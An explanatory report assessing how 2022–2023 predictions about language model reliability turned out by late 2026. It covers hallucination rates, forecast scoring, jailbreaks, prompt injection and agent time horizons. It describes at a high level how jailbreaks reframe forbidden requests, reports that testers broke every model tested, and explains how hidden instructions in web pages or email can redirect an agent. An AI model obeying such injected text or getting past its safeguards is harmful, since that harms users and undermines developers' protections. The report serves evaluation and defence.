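# How predictions from 2022 and 2023 about language model reliability turned out

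## What was being predicted and how a forecast is scored

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. In 2022 and 2023 they moved from research laboratories into everyday use, and company executives, academics, journalists and users of forecasting websites publicly predicted whether the models would become reliable, and by when. Some named a year, and some also gave a probability. Many of the deadlines have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what had happened by December 2026.

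### From ChatGPT to the first agents

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of these models, on 30 November 2022. The first limitation OpenAI (2022) listed in its launch announcement was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote answers that sounded plausible but were wrong. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The part of training that rewarded answers people preferred had no source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Finally, human trainers wrote example answers for the model to imitate based on their own knowledge, but the ideal answer (sometimes "I don't know") depends on what the model has learned.

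Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, lost patience with ChatGPT's errors within days of its release, according to The Decoder. In December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in a tweet quoted by VentureBeat that "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now." In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error in an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 9%. Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, put the loss in market value at $100 billion.

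OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. Yet OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model's most important limitation was that it was still "not fully reliable". Auto-GPT came out about two weeks after GPT-4. It was the first widely popular *agent*, a language model run in a loop with tools so that it takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Fortune (2023) described a similar agent, BabyAGI, as software that could plan a campaign to gain Twitter followers and carry it out.

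Businesses were adopting generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) while doubting its accuracy. The consultancy McKinsey (2023) surveyed 1,684 people in April 2023, and a third said their organisations regularly used it. Respondents cited inaccuracy as a risk more often than cybersecurity or regulatory compliance, but only 32% said their organisations were doing anything to reduce inaccuracy.

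Forecasters at the time could find support for either view. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own factual tests, which its staff had designed to trip models up, and an optimist could expect such gains to continue. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI had just traced the errors to its training methods, and that a better score did not remove those causes.

### The four weaknesses

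A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In June 2023 a US federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited six nonexistent cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for precedents for a claim against the airline Avianca, and it invented decisions complete with quotations, according to CBS News' *Lawyers fined for filing bogus case law created by ChatGPT*. OpenAI distinguishes these *open-domain* hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, from *closed-domain* ones, in which a model that is supposed to use only a given text adds information that isn't in it, typically when summarizing an article.

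The *hallucination rate* is the share of false answers on a stated test, but that share can be calculated from different totals. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 falsely, and declines the other 20 because it does not know (an *abstention*). Its rate is 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted, and 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly. All three figures are legitimate, so two models' rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

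Poor *fact-checking* is the failure to catch a false claim in a user's question, a document or the model's own draft. OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT gave the example of a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An older model, InstructGPT, accepted the false date and said Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI said that GPT-4 could still accept obviously false statements from users and did not double-check its work when a mistake was likely.

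Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) attributes the weakness to ChatGPT having no yardstick for accuracy. That was slightly too strong as a claim about the underlying technology, because GPT-4 had some information about accuracy before later training degraded it. On a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right quite well after the first stage of training, but much less well after the later stage that turned it into an assistant.

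The third weakness concerns *safeguards*. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak can simply present the request in a different setting. OpenAI's testers gave an early version of GPT-4 a text laid out as a question on a gun-rights forum, which asked which websites sold unlicensed guns and said to ignore legalities. The early version filled in an answer, but the released version refused. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with forbidden requests, but acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed. In a related attack, *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

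Lastly, agents could not finish long tasks alone. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware asked Auto-GPT to build a three-page website for an invented web-design firm and specified that the firm collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the program delivered three pages, including a privacy policy that listed the kinds of personal data the firm might collect. BabyAGI was supposed to write five tutorials but kept rewriting its task list and starting again at the first task. The reviewer could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Later researchers measure this ability by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

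These weaknesses overlap. The false privacy policy was a hallucination and a failure to check as well as an agent's failure, and the reviewer noted that an agent amplifies the underlying model's mistakes by continuing to act on them. Still, reducing one weakness doesn't necessarily reduce another. A model that makes fewer false statements may be just as easy to jailbreak, so nobody can score a forecast about "reliability" in general until it is clear which weaknesses it covers.

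### What makes a prediction scorable

A fully scorable prediction has a date, a measurable outcome and a probability. The title of Barrett's *A.I. chatbots like ChatGPT are a long way from being trustworthy* (2023) is a forecast of sorts, but "a long way" has no defined length, so no later event could prove it wrong. By contrast, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires a fivefold reduction in hallucinations compared with GPT-4 at its release, by 30 June 2025. Participants answer with a percentage probability.

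Such questions come with *resolution criteria*, rules fixed in advance that decide whether the forecast came true. Even professionals find it difficult to write good ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. In a sample of 100 questions written by their own software, a human checker annulled three, each time because the data needed for a verdict were unavailable. Forecasts about AI run into this problem easily, since companies withdraw old models and researchers abandon old tests. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its service for developers in October 2026, after which it was too late to rerun a comparison with it.

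Most public statements have no resolution criteria. In an invented example, "The problem will be largely solved by 2025," each part has reasonable strict and loose interpretations.

| Words | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the problem" | false statements of any kind, in all leading chatbots | false answers to everyday questions, in the best chatbot |
| "largely solved" | so rare that users need not check | much rarer than at the time of the forecast |
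| "by 2025" | before 1 January 2025 | by 31 December 2025 |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best chatbot answered 20 in 100 everyday questions falsely at the start of 2023, 8 at the end of 2024 and 3 at the end of 2025, while leading chatbots still gave false answers to a quarter of the questions on a harder test. Both markers can use these data without making a mistake and still disagree. The forecaster was right on the lenient reading, because false answers to everyday questions fell by 85% within the deadline, but plainly wrong on the strict reading.

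The strict reading is strict towards whoever made the prediction, including sceptics. Suppose someone wrote in 2023 that "chatbots will still be making things up in 2025". On the lenient reading, a single false statement by one chatbot in 2025 makes the forecast correct. The strict reading requires false statements to remain common enough to get in the way of ordinary use. Applying the strict reading to optimists and the lenient one to sceptics would favour the sceptics from the start. A verdict is firm when both readings support it. If the readings disagree, both verdicts stand, and the difference reflects the forecast's wording more than the forecaster's foresight.

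### Two ways of scoring a probability

For forecasts that do carry a number, the older of the two common scores comes from meteorology. Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade their work when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the question. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. For a yes/no question the score is then

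(1 − p)²

and lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and 0.81 if it fails to happen. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead. Its *baseline score* for a yes/no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where higher is better. With p = 0.5 the logarithm is −1 and the score is 0. With p = 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.152, which gives about 85. With p = 0.1 it is about −3.32, which gives about −232. These values agree with Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, where the formula first appears with natural logarithms and then in a rearranged form equivalent to this one, and where a 90% forecast earns +85 if the answer is yes and −232 if it is no.

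| Probability given to what happened (p) | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | +99 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +85 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | +68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | −132 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −232 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −564 |

The two scores differ most in how much they penalize confident mistakes. Lowering the probability given to the actual outcome from 10% to 1% adds only 0.17 to the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, but lowers the baseline score by 332 points. Metaculus prefers the baseline score, which is logarithmic, because it aims to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal. It accepts no probability below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so the worst possible baseline score is −897.

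Both rules are *proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an expected baseline score of +28 for saying 80%, +21 for saying 90% and −34 for saying 99%. An exaggerated forecast scores higher when the event turns out as predicted, but exaggerating lowers a forecaster's average score over many questions.

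Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, so the published score will usually differ from the score of the last forecast alone. In the site's example, a forecaster makes no forecast on the first of five days, then gives 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth, and the event happens. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. A crowd that was wrong for a year and right in the final month can therefore end with a poor score.

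### Calibration and telling events apart

A good score depends on calibration and on telling likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster is *calibrated* if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Suppose six of twenty yes/no questions turn out yes, which is close to the usual share on Metaculus. Forecaster A gives all twenty a 30% chance. A is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but A's forecasts don't distinguish the six from the rest. Forecaster B gives 50% to ten questions, of which five turn out yes, and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. B is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.17 by separating the likelier events from the rest. Forecaster C sorts the questions exactly as B does but says 90% where B says 50%. C scores 0.25, the same as for answering 50% to everything, because overconfidence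 cancels the benefit of sorting the questions well.

Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast 1,499 questions and split each model's Brier score into its components. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, but worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. Its overall score was also worse (0.155 against 0.149).

This arithmetic requires a stated probability. If an executive says flatly that a problem will be gone by 2025 and it is still there, the statement was wrong, but its calibration can't be measured, because calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes. The baseline score would be −32 if the executive meant 60% and −564 if the executive meant 99%, so it would depend on the scorer's guess. Meteorologists make the same distinction. The methods that the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, lists for checking forecasts in words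 include yes/no and category comparisons, while the probabilistic methods are for forecasts that state probabilities. Even with a stated probability, one forecast cannot establish calibration, because the event either happens or does not. It takes many questions to tell a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

### Which forecasts count

The forecasts examined here date from 2022 and 2023. Later forecasts are used only for comparison, because someone writing in 2025 had already seen two years of results. To count, a forecast must be public, concern at least one of the four weaknesses, and be testable against evidence from before the end of 2026. Altman's tweet about not relying on ChatGPT "right now" does not qualify because it described the present. A forecast with a deadline after 2026 stays open unless the predicted event has already occurred.

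Claims that something is impossible need their own scoring rule because most of them have no date. A claim that no language model will ever do a certain thing can be refuted by a single counterexample but never confirmed by waiting. The best score it can get by December 2026 is therefore "not yet refuted".

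## False statements by language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models made far fewer false statements in everyday use at the end of 2026 than in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The size of the decline depends on the test. No published test measured models on the same questions throughout the period, so tracing the change means combining results from tests with different questions, grading methods and rules on web search.

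### The GPT-4 baseline

Many forecasts from 2023 use GPT-4 as their point of comparison. OpenAI tested it with sets of questions on nine subjects and measured the share of all answers that agreed with a person's ideal answer. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on these tests. The system card, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model, reports that GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations (additions to a given text).

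Neither figure is a hallucination rate. A gain in accuracy does not show how often GPT-4 made things up, because an answer that doesn't match the ideal one may be either false or an admission of ignorance.

OpenAI also used TruthfulQA, a public test that asks a model to pick the true statement from among false ones that sound right. After its first stage of training, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. It improved much more after a later stage, in which people rated its answers. It no longer chose the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the last name of an American guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

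Other researchers later measured GPT-4's rate of false statements. *HALoGEN* (2025) splits the answers of 14 models into individual claims and checks them with software, so its rates are percentages of claims, not of questions. On tasks where a model should answer, GPT-4's rate averaged 29% but ranged from 3% to 86% depending on the task. GPT-3.5 was about as factual as GPT-4 on these tasks, which is hard to square with the 19-point gain, though GPT-4 was better at declining requests it should refuse. A fivefold reduction from GPT-4's rate could therefore mean 17% or 0.6%, depending on the task.

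### Questions answered from memory

In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer. OpenAI picked many of them because earlier models got them wrong. In the standard version the model has no web search, and a second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two small models, o4-mini from April 2025 and gpt-5-thinking-mini from August. The last two rows below can be calculated from the first three.

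| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| False, of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Declined, of all questions | 1% | 52% |
| False, of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| False, of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini. It made fewer false statements because it declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. False answers fell almost threefold as a share of all questions, but only 1.4-fold as a share of the questions each model attempted. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

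OpenAI's o4-mini and the larger o3 did worse than the older o1 on one of the company's own tests. All three are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people, and the models took it without web search. In OpenAI's system card of April 2025, o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%.

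But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, o1 gave false answers to about 30% and o3 to about 80%. OpenAI later attributed such false answers to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A prediction that each new generation would make fewer false statements than the last would have failed on this test within about two years of GPT-4's release.

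### Everyday prompts with web search

SimpleQA and PersonQA are harsh tests because they ask for obscure facts and don't let the model look them up, which is not how most people use a chatbot. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also tested models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT traffic and let them search the web. A language model with web access graded the responses. It found at least one major factual error in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, a leading ChatGPT model of 2024, and in 22% of those from o3. For GPT-5, the share was 11.6% when it answered straight away and 4.8% when it reasoned first.

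The reduction from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with reasoning is 4.3-fold, and GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4. These figures are the most encouraging from 2025 and the closest to ordinary use. However, they come from the company selling the model, and an automatic grader can miss errors that a specialist would catch.

OpenAI's figures for 2026 are harder to use because the company changed them after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in early September. At 2:23 p.m., the page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2.9-fold improvement. At 5:20 p.m., it listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, a 4.7-fold improvement, and OpenAI kept changing the metric afterwards. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the performance available to users.

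Multiplying the 4.3-fold reduction by the later 4.7-fold one does not show that false statements became about twenty times rarer than with GPT-4o, because the two results don't form a continuous series. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 4.8% in 2025, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 9.4% in 2026. Either OpenAI's models got worse in between or, more likely, the later test was harder or counted false statements differently.

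A change in the sample could produce such a gap by itself. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers performance in cases flagged by users. In flagged cases a model has probably already made a mistake, so although they are a sensible way to compare two models, they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user encounters a false statement.

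### Guessing and abstaining on AA-Omniscience

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from outside the AI developers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, which the model answers in writing instead of choosing from a list. They cover business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, and software. The model answers from memory, without web search, and each reply counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

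Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a model that always guesses will score close to 100% however much it knows.

The leading models differed widely by this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, around the time Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum reasoning effort and the Google models at "high", but this difference is unlikely to account for gaps of this size.

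The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the false share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If Astra answered 70 of every 100 questions correctly, which is an assumed figure, it would have given false answers to 59% of the other 30, or about 18. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly.

A model can even know more, make fewer false statements and still have the higher rate. Take two invented models and 100 questions.

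| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| False | 12 | 15 |
| Declined | 8 | 35 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |

Model A's rate is twice Model B's because A guesses at most of the few questions it can't answer correctly. Users who can check the answers would probably prefer A, while those who can't may prefer B, which answers "I don't know" far more often but still makes more false statements in total in this example.

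Real models have produced a similar pattern. The DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 88%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly with a rate of 58%. The article described the rate as a share of all answers, but it can't be, because 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%. As a share of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the rates mean that Gemini gave false answers to about 40% of all questions and Claude to about 33%. Unlike in the invented example, the model that answered more questions correctly also made more false statements.

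Artificial Analysis publishes a net score as well, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, and this makes it possible to recover the whole breakdown. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%. If c is the share of questions it answers correctly, then

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which gives a c of about 0.59 and false answers to about 5% of all questions. The same sum works for Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48. For Claude Fable 5.1 the firm gives the accuracy directly (68%, with a net score of 46). All figures in the table are percentages, and because of rounding they don't always add up to 100.

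| Model, October 2026 | Correct | False | Declined or partly correct | False, of questions not answered correctly | False, of full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 24 |

The last column, which gives the chance that a full answer is false, is perhaps the most useful to someone reading an answer. On these hard questions, that chance was about one in four for Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen for Carbon. Carbon was cautious, though, and left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. By the end of October, Google had released it only to selected users, so few people were benefiting from it yet.

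Models may have seen the answers to a published test in training. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so leaked answers don't explain the results.

Models improved quickly within a year. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. By October 2026, Carbon was giving about 13 correct answers for every false one. The share of all questions answered falsely fell from about 40% to about 5% for Google's top model and roughly halved for Anthropic's Opus models. Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on it than on the original, so the change probably hides some of the improvement.

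Most of Google's gain came from declining to answer more often, since the share of correct answers rose only from 54% to 59%. Much of the change had already appeared in an intermediate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that this model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, which puts it at about 50%.

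OpenAI's models improved more slowly on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, so it guessed on almost every question it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September 2026, with accuracy four points higher. That is a 1.8-fold improvement, whereas OpenAI's launch page had implied 2.9-fold and then 4.7-fold for the same two models. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% in November is not comparable with the 51%, because it comes from version 1.1 of the test and the 51% comes from the older set of questions.

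### Invented citations in court

False statements by language models also appear in court filings, which, unlike test questions, are real work that a person signs. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 cases at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them decided that year. By 10 October 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

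The database undercounts fake citations. In a statement beSpacific reproduced when the database had only 121 entries, Charlotin explained that it covers court decisions and not the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. If a lawyer withdraws a false citation before the judge rules on it, there may be no decision to list. An analysis of the American cases by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. The database also counts cases rather than citations, so the 2023 Avianca filing, with its six invented decisions, takes up a single row.

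The tripling is not evidence that models had become less truthful, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 1% contain a false citation, which makes 100 bad filings. If they prepare 100,000 the next year and only 0.3% are bad, the count triples to 300 even though the rate has fallen by 70%.

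Detection has probably improved too. Charlotin invites readers to send in cases and has built software that checks references automatically. Judges who have seen one invented precedent presumably check more carefully for others. Older decisions can also enter the list late. Some filers may have used old or free models that scored much worse than the leading ones.

Specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents and then write an answer from them also hallucinated. In a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites, each tool did so on 17% to 33% of the queries that the researchers put to it. The tools they tested are now old, so the figures don't describe the products of late 2026, but they show that access to the right documents was not enough to prevent false statements.

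The court record is therefore strong evidence that false statements persisted, though it does not reliably show how often models made them. More than three years after a court fined lawyers in the Avianca case, invented citations were still reaching judges, in larger numbers than ever.

### Three thresholds

Most forecasts about hallucination concern whether models would make false statements much less often, five times less often than GPT-4, or not at all. In the table, the lenient reading covers everyday questions answered by the best system with web search. The strict reading covers leading models in general and includes hard questions answered from memory.

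| By December 2026 | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Much reduced | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced fivefold since GPT-4 | Probably | No |
| Eliminated | No | No |

False statements were *much reduced*, and this verdict is firm. On everyday prompts with web search, the share of responses with a major error fell from about 20% with GPT-4o to about 5% with GPT-5. On hard questions answered from memory, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all improved substantially between late 2025 and late 2026. o3 and o4-mini were a temporary setback.

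A *fivefold* reduction, the size named in the Metaculus question, is harder to judge because no published test compares the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with the best models of 2026. OpenAI had reached a 4.3-fold reduction on everyday prompts by August 2025, measured from a model newer than GPT-4, and its models have improved since. The best systems probably passed fivefold by the end of 2026.

The prediction fails on the strict reading, which requires a fivefold cut. No rate can exceed 100%, so a model that scores above 20% cannot have cut any earlier model's rate on the same test fivefold. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%, would pass if GPT-4 had scored 55% or more, which is quite possible, but one company's models are not enough to support a claim about leading models in general.

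False statements were not eliminated in any sense of the word. OpenAI has pointed out that some models score nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, and so hardly hallucinate on them. The same models can still fail on harder questions. Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most cautious model in the AA-Omniscience results, gave a false answer to 4% of the questions it did not get right.

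## Safeguards and autonomous agents, 2023 to 2026

Safeguards improved between 2023 and 2026, but in late 2026 testers could still jailbreak every model they tried. The best-protected models took far more work to jailbreak than earlier models had. Agents changed more than safeguards did. In 2023 they almost never finished a software task that would take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 the best of them could finish roughly half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, but they still did worse than people on work that a program can't check.

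### Can safeguards be bypassed, and how easily?

Forecasts about jailbreaks often merge the question of whether anyone can get past a model's safeguards with the question of how much work it takes. A single success settles the first question, but the amount of work can differ between models and topics.

The fullest evidence on safeguards is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. By then, the institute had found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

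This was still true a year later. In a November 2026 contest included in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, people attacked 24 models and broke all of them at least once. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

The effort needed to get past safeguards has risen, at least in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. For the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and a newly developed attack, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expected a novice to need far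 longer.

The institute links this progress to extra layers of protection. Developers trained models more carefully to refuse, added systems that monitor conversations in real time, and found and repaired universal jailbreaks faster. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy *defence-in-depth*. If one safeguard fails, another may still stop the request.

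However, the 40-fold increase applies to only two systems and one topic, biology. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other recent systems. Topics other than biology were often much easier to attack, and systems answered a few malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are especially hard to protect. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the next full edition of the international report, also describes safeguards as improving but still possible to circumvent, and open-weight models as particularly exposed.

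The institute found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences. This counts against the expectation that the jailbreak problem would go away as models became more intelligent.

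A prediction that jailbreaks would still exist in 2026 came true both for the best-defended systems and topics (the lenient reading) and for leading models and forbidden requests in general (the strict reading). A prediction that jailbreaks would become much harder came true only on the lenient reading.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection matters more for an agent than for a chatbot that only produces text, because an agent can act on the hidden instructions, for example by sending a file or changing a setting.

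Attacks of this kind became less successful during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Aikido, a security software company, describes a chart in the 2026 edition that covers models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Success rates fell gradually, but most of the models remained vulnerable, many after relatively few attempts. Aikido advises assuming that any agent that reads untrusted material is vulnerable, and the chart supports this advice, although Aikido has a commercial interest in giving it.

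Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 7% per attempt, so a developer and a critic could quote very different figures for the same defence. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so the single-attempt figure is probably more misleading for a system that strangers can attack repeatedly.

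Prompt injection, much like jailbreaking, had become harder to carry out but had not been solved. A forecast that it would still work in 2026 was right.

### How METR measures what agents can do

In 2023 Auto-GPT could carry out dozens of steps without help but could not keep to its instructions. For example, it wrote a privacy policy for a firm that collected no data. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar limit in its tests. In late 2023 the most advanced models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the most advanced models at that time succeeded more than 40% of the time.

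The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method starts with paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. According to a review of the method on emptysqua.re, people failed a task if they gave up, gave a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

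METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

Next, an agent attempts every task, usually six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores where necessary. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

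P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works on them. When the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a freelancer or new hire could do in that time, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

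### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, judging from later models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 29 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every 165 days. Going back 5.3 doublings from GPT-5 gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, while METR's revised figures give about two minutes. The estimate is rough because individual models lie above or below the trend.

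When METR changed its task set and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed substantially (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

In early 2025 the longest time horizons were around an hour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes (emptysqua.re), and OpenAI's o3 reached 1 hour 32 minutes (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025). At the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

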